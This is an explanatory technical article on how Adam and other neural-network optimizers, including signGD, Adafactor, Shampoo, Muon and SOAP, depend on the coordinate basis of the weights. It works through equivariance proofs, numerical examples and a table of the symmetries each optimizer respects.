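# How Adam and similar optimizers depend on the coordinate basis, and how to predict what training changes

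## Gradients, update rules and changes of basis

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs fit a set of examples. An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch of examples into a change in the weights. The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, arrives at the same network whatever coordinates are used for the weights. But with Adam, for years the standard choice for language models, two runs can start from the same function, receive the same data in the same order and finish with different functions because their weights lay along different axes at the start. Predicting what training will change in a network therefore requires knowing which axes the optimizer works along.

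### Weights, loss and gradient

Put all $d$ weights of a network into one list, $w = (w_1, \dots, w_d)$. The loss $f(w)$ is a single number for how badly the network does on the training examples with these weights; a language model's loss is high when the model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. The gradient $g = \nabla f(w)$ is a list of the same length, whose $i$-th entry is the rate at which the loss rises as $w_i$ alone grows. A small change $\Delta$ of the weights changes the loss by about $g \cdot \Delta$, the sum of the products entry by entry. Gradient descent moves against the gradient:

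$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. In practice, training runs compute $g_t$ on a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

Networks hold most of their weights in matrices, although a single list is convenient for definitions. A layer that passes signals from $n$ neurons to $m$ neurons has an $m \times n$ matrix $W$, with one entry for each connection. The gradient with respect to $W$ is a matrix $G$ of the same shape. Bowdoin's *The muon optimizer* points out that it makes some sense to keep the weights in matrices instead of flattening them into one vector. Three of the optimizers described here, Adafactor, Shampoo and Muon, depend on the matrix shape.

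### The same weights in other coordinates

A basis is the set of coordinate axes in which one writes weights, or activations, the numbers that flow between layers. The native basis is the one in which the computer stores them, with one axis per stored number. A rotation is a change to another set of perpendicular axes that keeps all lengths and angles. As a matrix it satisfies $R^\top R = I$, and the new coordinates of $w$ are $Rw$. With two weights and a turn of 45 degrees, the new coordinates are $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(w_2 - w_1)/\sqrt2$. Each of them mixes the old weights, but the pair holds the same information, and $R^\top$ translates it back. (Mirror images count as rotations here. They make no difference to Adam, which treats an axis and its reverse alike.)

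In a transformer, the architecture of current language models, the residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer adds its output to this vector. The stream's coordinates correspond to the rows or columns of most of the model's weight matrices, so changing the stream's axes also changes the axes of those weights.

A loss is invariant under a rotation if rotating the weights leaves its value unchanged. An optimizer is equivariant if rotating the problem rotates its whole path in the same way. A loss can be invariant even when the optimizer is not equivariant. For example, the bowl $f(w) = \tfrac12(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ depends only on the distance from the origin, so it is invariant under every rotation. Gradient descent moves straight toward the origin from any starting point. Suppose another optimizer moves every weight by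 the same small amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. From $(3, 1)$ it moves diagonally to $(2, 0)$, where the second weight has reached its best value, and then along the first axis to the origin. From $(\sqrt{10}, 0)$, which is the same distance from the origin and has the same loss, it moves straight to the origin. Only the first path bends, so no rotation carries one onto the other.

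Real networks contain invariances of this kind. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studies a loss that depends on two matrices $U$ and $V$ only through the product $UV^\top$. Multiplying both matrices on the right by the same rotation $Q$ gives $UQQ^\top V^\top = UV^\top$, so the loss does not change. This does not determine whether the optimizer makes equivalent updates to the original and rotated matrices.

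Rotating the weights alone changes the value of most losses, so the definition of equivariance has to rotate the loss together with the weights. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the loss in the new coordinates as $f^{(R)}(z) = f(R^\top z)$, which rotates $z$ back and then evaluates $f$. Suppose an optimizer passes through $w_1, w_2, \dots$ when it starts at $w_0$ on the loss $f$. It is equivariant if, for every rotation $R$, it passes through $Rw_1, Rw_2, \dots$ when it starts at $Rw_0$ on the loss $f^{(R)}$. Rotating the weights from the second run back then gives exactly the same networks as the first run.

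The proof for gradient descent takes three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla f^{(R)}(z) &= R\,\nabla f(R^\top z) && \text{by the chain rule} \\
\nabla f^{(R)}(Rw_t) &= R\,\nabla f(w_t) = R\,g_t && \text{since } R^\top R = I \\
Rw_t - \eta R\,g_t &= R\,(w_t - \eta\, g_t) = R\,w_{t+1}
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line holds because the update is linear in the gradient, so $R$ factors out. This step may fail for any rule that applies a nonlinear function to the individual entries of the gradient.

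### The update rules

**Gradient descent with momentum** replaces the current gradient with a fading sum of past ones, so that speed builds up in directions where successive gradients agree:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, m_t$$

The sum is still linear in the gradients, and the proof carries over.

**SignGD** keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every weight moves by exactly $\eta$, up or down (a weight whose gradient is exactly zero stays put):

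$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(g_t)$$

This rule produced the bent path in the round bowl. *signSGD* (Bernstein, Wang and colleagues, 2018) studied it partly because it lets each machine send only one bit per weight when many machines train one model together. The paper's variant, signum, takes the sign of the momentum instead of the gradient.

**Adam**, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, divides a running average of the gradient by the root of a running average of the squared gradient, separately for every weight:

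$$
\begin{aligned}
m_t &= (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1\, m_{t-1} && \text{average of the gradient} \\
v_t &= (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2\, v_{t-1} && \text{average of its square}
\end{aligned}
$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}, \qquad \hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \quad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

Adam performs all operations entry by entry. The average $v_t$ is the second moment. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and dividing by $1-\beta^t$ corrects this. Kingma and Ba suggested $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. With these values, the first average covers roughly the last ten steps and the second roughly the last thousand. If every gradient becomes a hundred times larger, the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor, so the step stays the same apart from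 the effect of the tiny $\epsilon$.

Adam depends on the coordinate basis because it squares each gradient component separately. The gradient $(3, 1)$ has squares $(9, 1)$. In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is $(2.83, -1.41)$, with squares $(8, 2)$. Rotating the original squares gives $(7.07, -5.66)$, which can't be a vector of squares because one entry is negative. So rotating Adam's second moment from one basis to another does not give the second moment it would have accumulated there. Only the sum of the squares, 10, is the same in both bases.

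**AdamW** adds weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, outside the division:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} - \eta\lambda\, w_t$$

An alternative to AdamW's separate decay term $\lambda w_t$ is to add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss and leave Adam unchanged. For plain gradient descent, the two methods are equivalent after rescaling $\lambda$. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that they differ for Adam, because Adam's division also applies to the penalty's gradient, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. The penalty's effect therefore depends on the axes. AdamW's separate term rotates with the weights, so AdamW's dependence on the basis comes entirely from its Adam part.

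The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on which version of the AdamW formula is used. The common version above multiplies the decay by the learning rate, but Loshchilov and Hutter's original formula does not. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a textbook that calls AdamW the default in many frameworks, also uses the common version. Maes and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a peak learning rate of 0.0006, so the decay shrinks the weights by at most 0.006% per step. Under the original formula, the same $\lambda$ could remove a tenth of every weight at each step.

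**Adafactor** saves memory by storing only the row sums $r$ and column sums $c$ of the averaged squared gradients of a matrix, and rebuilds an approximate second moment from them:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t\, \frac{G_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t}}, \qquad \hat V_{ij} = \frac{r_i\, c_j}{\sum_k r_k}$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, that means storing 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Adafactor* (Shazeer and Stern, 2018) also drops momentum, caps the typical size of an update, and makes $\eta_t$ proportional to the typical size of the matrix's entries. The reconstruction is exact only when the table of squares is a column times a row. If a 2 by 2 gradient has 3 in the top left corner and 1 elsewhere, its squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, but the reconstruction from row and column sums gives 8.33, 1.67, 1.67 and 0.33. Before the cap, the first step then has entries 1.04, 0.77, 0.77 and 1.73, so the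 bottom right weight moves most even though its gradient is among the smallest. On the paper's translation benchmark, the approximation lowered the score only slightly, from 25.6 with the full second moment to 25.4.

Adam, signGD, RMSProp (essentially Adam without gradient averaging) and Lion (a sign rule with momentum) are coordinate-wise optimizers, which means they rescale each weight's update using that weight's own gradient statistics. Adafactor approximates such statistics. Matrix optimizers treat a weight matrix as a whole, and describing them requires singular values. Any matrix $G$ maps a set of perpendicular input directions $v_i$ to perpendicular output directions $u_i$ and stretches each by a factor $\sigma_i$, called a singular value, so $G = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. Rotating the input or output axes rotates the corresponding directions but doesn't change the singular values.

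**Shampoo** accumulates two matrices of gradient statistics, one for each side of the weight matrix, and uses them to shrink the step along directions in which past gradients were large:

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + G_t G_t^\top, \qquad B_t = B_{t-1} + G_t^\top G_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, A_t^{-1/4}\, G_t\, B_t^{-1/4}$$

Those directions need not be coordinate axes. In *Shampoo*, Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018) designed the pair as a practical substitute for a much larger matrix that relates every weight of a layer to every other. For the layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that full matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while Shampoo's two matrices have 34 million in total.

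**Muon**, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, takes the momentum matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1:

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\big(\gamma\, \mathrm{msign}(M_t) + \lambda W_t\big), \qquad \mathrm{msign}\Big(\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top\Big) = \sum_{\sigma_i > 0} u_i v_i^\top$$

The decay term and the factor $\gamma = 0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ are later additions for large models. A full-rank $m \times n$ matrix whose singular values all equal 1 has entries of typical size $1/\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$, so the factor brings the typical entry of the update to 0.2, about what AdamW produces. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), the language models Moonlight and Kimi K2 use 0.2 as the constant in this factor, and DeepSeek-V4 uses 0.18. PyTorch offers both this scaling and the original one, so a Muon learning rate is hard to interpret without knowing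 which scaling was used.

Muon applies only to matrices. *AdaMuon* (2025) notes that Adam usually still trains one-dimensional parameters, such as biases. Predictions about a model "trained with Muon" therefore have to start with which optimizer updated which weights.

### Adam's first step is a signGD step

At the first step both averages contain a single gradient, and the bias correction cancels the factors in front of it:

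$$\hat m_1 = \frac{(1-\beta_1)\, g_1}{1-\beta_1} = g_1, \qquad \hat v_1 = \frac{(1-\beta_2)\, g_1^2}{1-\beta_2} = g_1^2, \qquad \frac{\hat m_1}{\sqrt{\hat v_1}} = \frac{g_1}{|g_1|} = \mathrm{sign}(g_1)$$

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, give this argument with $\epsilon$ set to zero, and add that Adam coincides with signGD at every step if $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both zero. SignGD is therefore Adam without any memory of past gradients, which is why so much theory about Adam starts with it. It moves a weight with gradient 3 and a weight with gradient 0.0003 equally far. With a positive $\epsilon$, the ratio is $g/(|g| + \epsilon)$, which is still nearly the sign of $g$ unless the gradient entry is about as small as $\epsilon$.

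Later steps differ from signGD to the extent that gradients fluctuate. A weight whose gradient stays constant moves by $\eta$ at each step. If the noise in the gradient is three times as large as its mean, the average movement falls to about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, of that. If a weight's gradient has been zero for a long time and then becomes nonzero, the weight jumps by up to $0.1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2$ times $\eta$ with the default settings, which is the upper bound that Kingma and Ba derive for this case.

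Similarly, Shampoo's first step has the same direction as Muon's if we leave out the small constant that Shampoo adds for stability. $A_1^{-1/4}$ and $B_1^{-1/4}$ each divide the singular value $\sigma_i$ of $G_1$ by $\sqrt{\sigma_i}$. Together they turn it into 1, so the step is $\mathrm{msign}(G_1)$.

### One gradient and two sets of axes

Suppose a network has two weights and the gradient is $(3, 1)$. If we ignore the step size and the minus sign, gradient descent steps along $(3, 1)$, so the first weight moves three times as far as the second. SignGD steps along $(1, 1)$ and moves both weights by the same amount.

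Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. In the new coordinates the gradient is $\big(\tfrac{3+1}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{1-3}{\sqrt2}\big) = (2.83, -1.41)$, and its sign is $(1, -1)$. Translated back to the original weights, the step is

$$\Big(\frac{1-(-1)}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{1+(-1)}{\sqrt2}\Big) = (1.41,\ 0)$$

The second weight no longer moves, although the loss, the network and the gradient are the same as before. The choice of axes therefore decides which weights change. Gradient descent, taken through the same change of basis and back, still gives $(3, 1)$.

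The steps $(1, 1)$ and $(1.41, 0)$ change the network differently, but they would be hard to tell apart from the loss alone. They are equally long, and by the rule $g \cdot \Delta$ they lower the loss by 4 and 4.24 per unit of step size. A gradient descent step of that length, which changes the network in a third way, would lower it by 4.47.

With axes turned by 30 degrees, the step is $(1.37, -0.37)$. The second weight moves opposite to the direction its own gradient entry indicates, but the loss still falls. Adam's first step matches signGD's in each of these cases. In an actual training run, the axes are those in which the code happens to store the matrices. These axes are fairly good for Adam, since Maes and colleagues found that transformers train more slowly when random axes replace them.

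## Working out which changes of basis an optimizer ignores

The comparison of $(1, 1)$ with $(1.41, 0)$ was one run of a test that works for any optimizer. Rotate a gradient, apply the update rule to it, and check whether the result is the original update rotated in the same way. For a rule $\Phi$ that computes the update from the current gradient alone, passing means

$$\Phi(Rg) = R\,\Phi(g) \quad \text{for every gradient } g$$

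An optimizer may pass the test for some rotations $R$ and fail it for others. The rotations for which it passes are the changes of basis it ignores. If the update rule has no memory of earlier steps, checking one step is enough, because matching updates keep the weights matched and the same argument applies at the next step, as in the proof for gradient descent.

Most optimizers also carry running averages from step to step, so Singh requires a fixed conversion that turns the original run's stored quantities into the rotated run's at every step. Momentum has such a conversion, because summing rotated gradients gives the same result as rotating their sum. Adam's second moment has none for a general rotation, as the squares of $(3, 1)$ showed. The easiest check is to start both runs with empty averages, take a few dozen steps, rotate the second run's weights back and compare. In Singh's 40-step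 test, the two gradient descent runs differed by less than one part in $10^{15}$, which is rounding error, while the two Adam runs differed by as much as 91%.

### Why reordering and sign flips pass

Adam behaves differently after a rotation that mixes axes, but not after one that only reorders or reverses them. Exchanging the two axes of the earlier example and reversing one turns the gradient $(3, 1)$ into $(-1, 3)$. The squares change from $(9, 1)$ to $(1, 9)$, and Adam's first step changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, 1)$, which is the old step with the same exchange and reversal. The same holds for any such change, called a signed permutation, because squaring removes the signs and reordering the entries before or after squaring gives the same result.

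Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, proved that Adam and signGD are equivariant to permutations but not to rotations in general. They also proved that a small change to Adam removes the problem. Scalar-Adam, which they call AdaSGD, keeps one second moment for all $d$ weights:

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,\frac{\lVert g_t\rVert^2}{d}$$

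A rotation doesn't change the length of the gradient, so Scalar-Adam's $v_t$ is the same in every rotated basis. For the gradient $(3, 1)$, the mean square is 5 and the first step is $(3, 1)/\sqrt5 = (1.34, 0.45)$. In axes turned by 45 degrees the step is $(1.26, -0.63)$, which is $(1.34, 0.45)$ in the original axes. Scalar-Adam still adapts its step to the overall size of the gradient, but unlike Adam, it can't give a weight with small gradients a relatively large step.

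The distance a change of basis moves the weights is a poor predictor of whether it will affect what Adam learns. Renumbering a layer's neurons, for example, can move the weights very far without affecting what Adam learns. Singh compared signed permutations with general rotations on a task in which two matrices had to reproduce measurements of an unknown third. Both moved the starting weights about equally far, by 1.41 and 1.42 times their own size respectively. After training with Adam, a signed permutation had changed the fitted matrix by about $5 \times 10^{-16}$ of its size, while the general rotations had changed it by 33% on average.

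### Rotating a list of weights and rotating a matrix

Shampoo and Muon are equivariant under only some rotations, although they are often listed beside gradient descent as equivariant optimizers. Suppose the gradient is a 2 by 2 matrix with diagonal $(3, 1)$ and zeros elsewhere. For a diagonal matrix, msign replaces each diagonal entry with its sign, so Muon's first step has diagonal $(1, 1)$. If we flatten the matrix into a list of four numbers and rotate the axes of the first and last by 45 degrees, the gradient's diagonal becomes $(2.83, -1.41)$ and Muon's step becomes $(1, -1)$. Translating that step back gives $(1.41, 0)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, which is exactly how signGD failed. Shampoo fails in the same way because its first step is also $\mathrm{msign}(G)$.

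Muon and Shampoo ignore changes of basis that rotate a layer's input and output axes separately. Multiplying an $m \times n$ gradient $G$ on the left by a rotation $P$ rotates the output axes and mixes the rows. Multiplying on the right by a rotation $Q$ rotates the input axes and mixes the columns. Together they take $G$ to $PGQ$, and an optimizer ignores the change if its update $\Phi(G)$ becomes $P\,\Phi(G)\,Q$. This family is far smaller than the family of all rotations of the flattened weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $P$ and $Q$ together have 16.8 million free angles, while a rotation of the flattened weights has about 141 trillion.

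The smaller family is usually the one that matters, because changing the axes of the activations always acts on whole rows or columns of a weight matrix. Rotating the axes of a transformer's residual stream is one example. Another is rotating a network's input data. If $x$ becomes $Ux$, then $W(Ux) = (WU)x$, which is a column rotation of the first weight matrix. A general rotation of the flattened list of weights can mix any weight with any other, and it doesn't correspond to any change of axes for the activations.

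**Shampoo.** Replace every past gradient $G$ with $PGQ$. Because $QQ^\top = I$ and $P^\top P = I$, the two accumulated matrices become

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum (PGQ)(PGQ)^\top &= P\Big(\sum GG^\top\Big)P^\top = PAP^\top \\
\sum (PGQ)^\top(PGQ) &= Q^\top\Big(\sum G^\top G\Big)Q = Q^\top BQ
\end{aligned}
$$

Taking a power of a symmetric matrix changes its eigenvalues and leaves its eigenvectors (the directions that the matrix only stretches) alone. A rotation does the opposite, so the order doesn't matter: $(PAP^\top)^{-1/4} = PA^{-1/4}P^\top$, and likewise for $B$. The step is then

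$$PA^{-1/4}P^\top \; PGQ \; Q^\top B^{-1/4}Q = P\,\big(A^{-1/4}GB^{-1/4}\big)\,Q$$

The result still holds when Shampoo adds a constant for stability, because that constant is a multiple of the identity matrix, which no rotation changes. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, proved the corresponding result for whole networks: when the input data rotate, the classifier that Shampoo learns rotates with them. Singh points out that some implementations depend on the axes again because they take Shampoo's direction but scale it with Adam's entry-by-entry step sizes.

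**Muon.** Write the momentum as $M = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. Then

$$PMQ = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(Pu_i)(Q^\top v_i)^\top$$

The vectors $Pu_i$ are still perpendicular and of length 1, as are the vectors $Q^\top v_i$, so this is a singular value decomposition of $PMQ$. Setting the singular values to 1 gives

$$\mathrm{msign}(PMQ) = \sum_{\sigma_i>0} (Pu_i)(Q^\top v_i)^\top = P\,\mathrm{msign}(M)\,Q$$

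Computing this decomposition would be slow, so Muon approximates the result. It divides $M$ by its overall size and then repeats a few Newton–Schulz steps of the form $X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X$, which push the singular values towards 1. If $X$ becomes $PXQ$, then $XX^\top$ becomes $PXX^\top P^\top$, and each of the three terms gains a factor of $P$ on the left and $Q$ on the right. Muon therefore passes the test in exact arithmetic, even though a few steps give only an approximation.

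This argument seems unlikely to explain why Muon works better when it averages the gradients before applying msign, although Lau and Su (2026) suggest that it does in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*. If every $\mathrm{msign}(G_t)$ turns into $P\,\mathrm{msign}(G_t)\,Q$, their average changes in the same way, so applying msign before averaging also passes the test. The two orders presumably differ in how they handle noise, which Lau and Su also mention.

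### What an equivariant rule must look like

Running the test on one optimizer at a time leaves open whether some cleverer entry-by-entry rule might pass. Singh proved that none can. Suppose a rule applies the same function $\phi$ to every entry of the gradient. Take a gradient whose only nonzero row is $(x, 0)$ and rotate its columns by an angle $\theta$, which gives $(x\cos\theta, x\sin\theta)$. For the first entry, equivariance requires

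$$\phi(x\cos\theta) = \phi(x)\cos\theta - \phi(0)\sin\theta$$

A half turn leaves a row of zeros unchanged but must reverse its update, so $\phi(0) = 0$. The remaining condition is $\phi(cx) = c\,\phi(x)$ for every $c$ between $-1$ and $1$, which only a straight line through the origin satisfies. The sign function fails this condition, and so does Adam's first step $g/(|g|+\epsilon)$. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard against very large steps, commutes with rotations if it limits the length of the whole gradient, but not if it limits each entry separately, because that is a nonlinear entrywise rule.

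Adafactor escapes this proof because its divisor depends on whole rows and columns, so Singh checked it separately. For the diagonal gradient with entries 3 and 1, the update is

$$\Phi(G) = \begin{pmatrix} 1.05 & 0 \\ 0 & 3.16 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Phi(G)\,Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.75 \\ -2.24 & 2.24 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Phi(GQ) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $Q$ turns the columns by 45 degrees. An equivariant rule would make the last two equal. Rotating the columns leaves Adafactor's row sums alone but changes its column sums from 9 and 1 to 5 and 5.

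Singh's structure theorem describes all the rules that do pass. An update rule that uses only the current gradient is equivariant to column rotations if and only if it has the form

$$\Phi(G) = H(GG^\top)\,G$$

where $H$ may be any function that turns the matrix $GG^\top$ into another matrix of the same size. Singh adapted the proof from earlier work on machine learning with physical symmetries, and it rests on what $GG^\top$ contains, namely the lengths of the rows of $G$ and the angles between them. Column rotations preserve these, and any two gradients that share them are column rotations of each other. Once a rule has an update for one such gradient, equivariance fixes its updates for all the others, so $GG^\top$ is the only thing left on which $H$ can depend. The factor $G$ on the right appears because of reflections. A reflection that leaves every row of $G$ in place must also leave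 the update in place, and this forces the rows of the update to be combinations of the rows of $G$.

Gradient descent has $H = \eta I$. Muon without momentum has $H = (GG^\top)^{-1/2}$ on the directions where the gradient isn't zero. A third rule, which divides each row of the gradient by its length, also fits, because the squared lengths are the diagonal entries of $GG^\top$, but it fails when $P$ mixes the rows. The theorem covers only one side of the matrix, which is enough for Singh's problem, where two matrices share a single set of inner axes. In a product of three or more matrices, the middle ones have inner axes on both sides and need the two-sided test. Lau and Su describe the rules that pass it, which keep the gradient's singular directions and change only the singular values. Equivariance doesn't determine how large to make each new value, and this choice is called the spectral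 schedule.

If an optimizer is steepest descent under a norm, its equivariance can be established by checking the norm, which measures the size of an update. Among all updates of size at most 1, steepest descent takes the one that lowers the loss fastest according to the gradient. If size means ordinary length, this is the gradient descent direction. If size means the largest entry, it is signGD, since every entry can then move by the full amount. If size means the largest singular value, it is $\mathrm{msign}(G)$. Singh proved that the optimizer is equivariant to column rotations if $\lVert MQ\rVert = \lVert M\rVert$ for every matrix $M$ and rotation $Q$, provided that it also breaks ties in an equivariant way. This is because the rotation leaves the set of allowed updates unchanged, so the best update rotates with the gradient. Rotations preserve singular values and total length, but they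 can change the largest entry. For example, rotating $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees reduces its largest entry from 1 to 0.71.

A suitable norm proves that an optimizer is equivariant, but an optimizer without one may still be equivariant. The rule $\Phi(G) = -G$, which would step uphill, passes the rotation test although it is not steepest descent under any norm. Shampoo is a more practical example. Its norm contains the accumulated matrices $A$ and $B$, and it changes under rotation if one holds them fixed. In a real rotated run $B$ rotates as well, and the two changes cancel. For an optimizer with memory, one therefore has to rotate the stored quantities before checking the norm.

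### Ten optimizers and their symmetries

The table lists signed permutations of individual weights separately from signed permutations of whole rows and columns, because matrix optimizers ignore a signed permutation only when it keeps each row and column together.

| Optimizer | Any rotation of the flattened weights | Rotations of rows and columns | Signed permutations of single weights | Signed permutations of rows and columns |
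|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scalar-Adam | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adam | no | no | yes | yes |
| RMSProp | no | no | yes | yes |
| signGD | no | no | yes | yes |
| Lion | no | no | yes | yes |
| Adafactor | no | no | no | yes |
| Shampoo | no | yes | no | yes |
| SOAP | no | yes, with conditions | no | yes |
| Muon | no | yes | no | yes |

Adafactor ignores fewer changes of basis than any other optimizer here. In the example above, moving the 1 from the bottom right corner to the top right, next to the 3, cuts its update from 3.16 to 1, because it now shares a row with a larger gradient. Adam would give it the same update in either place.

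The entry for scalar-Adam assumes a single second moment for the entire model. If each layer has its own second moment, the optimizer still ignores rotations within a layer, but not rotations that mix weights from different layers.

### Simple optimizers in rotated coordinates

SOAP stands for "Shampoo with Adam in the preconditioner's eigenbasis". It collects running averages of $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$, as Shampoo does, but uses them only to choose axes. Let the columns of $E$ and $F$ be the eigenvectors of the two averages. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) gives the full update, which without weight decay is

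$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,E\;\mathrm{Adam}\big(E^\top G_t F\big)\,F^\top$$

SOAP writes the gradient in the new axes, applies Adam there and translates the step back. If $G$ becomes $PGQ$, the eigenvectors become $PE$ and $Q^\top F$, and the gradient in the new axes is

$$(PE)^\top\,PGQ\,(Q^\top F) = E^\top GF$$

The axes come from the gradients, so they rotate with the problem. Adam therefore receives exactly the same numbers in both runs, and its sensitivity to the axes no longer matters.

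This argument needs well-defined eigenvectors, but eigenvectors are not quite unique. An eigenvector and its negative are equally valid, which doesn't matter here because sign flips don't affect Adam's training. When two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their two eigenvectors is also valid, and Adam's step depends on which pair the software returns. DePavia and colleagues consider exact ties among nonzero eigenvalues unlikely with real data. How SOAP updates its axes matters more in practice. *PINNeval* (2026), a benchmark of neural networks that solve physics equations, updates them only every few steps, with one quick refinement of the previous axes instead of a full calculation. The refined axes rotate with the problem only if the previous ones did, so a run that starts from the native axes keeps some dependence on them until the refined axes are close to the true eigenvectors. With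 $E$ and $F$ fixed at the identity, SOAP is the same as AdamW.

Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, use this idea to describe several matrix optimizers at once. In their simplified form, which leaves out averaging and rotates only one side, every update is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,E\,f(E^\top G)$$

Here $f$ is a simple base rule and $E$ holds the eigenvectors of $GG^\top$. The update is a one-sided SOAP if $f$ is Adam, the related optimizer SPlus if $f$ is the sign function, and Muon if $f$ divides each row by its length. In the Muon case, the eigenvectors of $GG^\top$ are the singular directions $u_i$, so the rows of $E^\top G$ are $\sigma_i v_i^\top$. Dividing each row by its length leaves $v_i^\top$, and multiplying by $E$ gives $\sum_i u_i v_i^\top = \mathrm{msign}(G)$.

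Rotating both sides makes the gradient diagonal in the new axes, with its singular values as the entries. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) uses this to show that Shampoo, SOAP and Muon take the same step in the simplified case without momentum. In real training, $E$ and $F$ summarize many past gradients, so the current gradient is no longer diagonal in those axes and the three steps differ.

With this view, we can also work out the symmetries of an unfamiliar optimizer from its parts. Rotating on the left makes any base rule equivariant to $P$. On the right, where nothing rotates, the base rule must itself be equivariant to $Q$. Dividing rows by their lengths is, which is why Muon needs only one rotation. Adam and the sign function are not, so a one-sided SOAP still depends on the axes of the unrotated side. This matters in practice because *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers*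 (2026) describes dropping one of the two sides as a common simplification. One-sided Shampoo, however, remains equivariant on both sides. Its step $G\,B^{-1/2}$ turns into $PGQ\,Q^\top B^{-1/2}Q = P\,(GB^{-1/2})\,Q$, because it is linear in $G$ wherever it doesn't rotate.

As Gong and colleagues note, rotating a base rule that is already equivariant has no effect: $E\,f(E^\top G) = E E^\top f(G) = f(G)$. Rotated gradient descent, for example, is the same as gradient descent. Their optimizer, ARO, keeps a basis-dependent rule and chooses axes in which that rule should lower the loss faster than along the eigenvectors. In language model training with up to 8 billion active parameters, they measured a speedup of 1.3 to 1.35 times over AdamW and 1.1 to 1.15 times over Muon. In their ablations, the choice of rotation mattered more than the choice of base rule. If that holds generally, much of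 the difference between Adam and the matrix optimizers comes from the axes they use.

### From the table to an actual training run

The table describes the textbook rules, but a real configuration can behave differently depending on settings such as Adam's $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v}$ for every weight, Adam divides by nearly the same number for each weight, and the update is close to $\hat m/\epsilon$. Adam then behaves almost like gradient descent with momentum and learning rate $\eta/\epsilon$, which is equivariant.

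In an example from Singh, a model's output is $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ both start at $(1, 0)$, and the loss is half the squared output. Rotating $u$ and $v$ together by 45 degrees leaves the output at 1. After one Adam step, the output is $\big(1 - \tfrac{\eta}{1+\epsilon}\big)^2$ from the original start and $\big(1 - \tfrac{\eta}{0.707+\epsilon}\big)^2$ from the rotated one. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, these are 0.81 and 0.74, so the output changes 38% more from the rotated start. With $\epsilon = 3$, they are 0.951 and 0.947. Both changes are smaller, and the rotated one is now only 8% larger. DePavia and colleagues saw a similar effect in a two-dimensional classification task with slightly rotated data. Raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to 3 moved the boundary that Adam learned closer to the one that gradient descent learned.

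Whether $\epsilon$ is large depends on the gradients. The same $\epsilon$ can be negligible in one layer and dominant in another, and multiplying the loss by a constant changes its relative size in every layer. Its position in the formula also matters. Xie and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{v + \epsilon}$, which is at least $10^{-4}$ when $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. Kingma and Ba divide by $\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon$, which can be as small as $10^{-8}$ for the same $\epsilon$.

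More importantly, in runs "with Muon", Adam usually trains more than the biases. According to Lau and Su, the common advice is to use Adam for the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and for the LM head, which turns the final activations into a score for each token. They say the advice for embeddings comes partly from theory and the advice for LM heads mostly from experience. In both matrices, each row belongs to a token and each column to an axis of the residual stream. Mixing the rows would mix different tokens together, so the only natural changes of basis on that side are permutations. Adam ignores those, but it doesn't ignore rotations of the columns, even though they only change the stream's axes.

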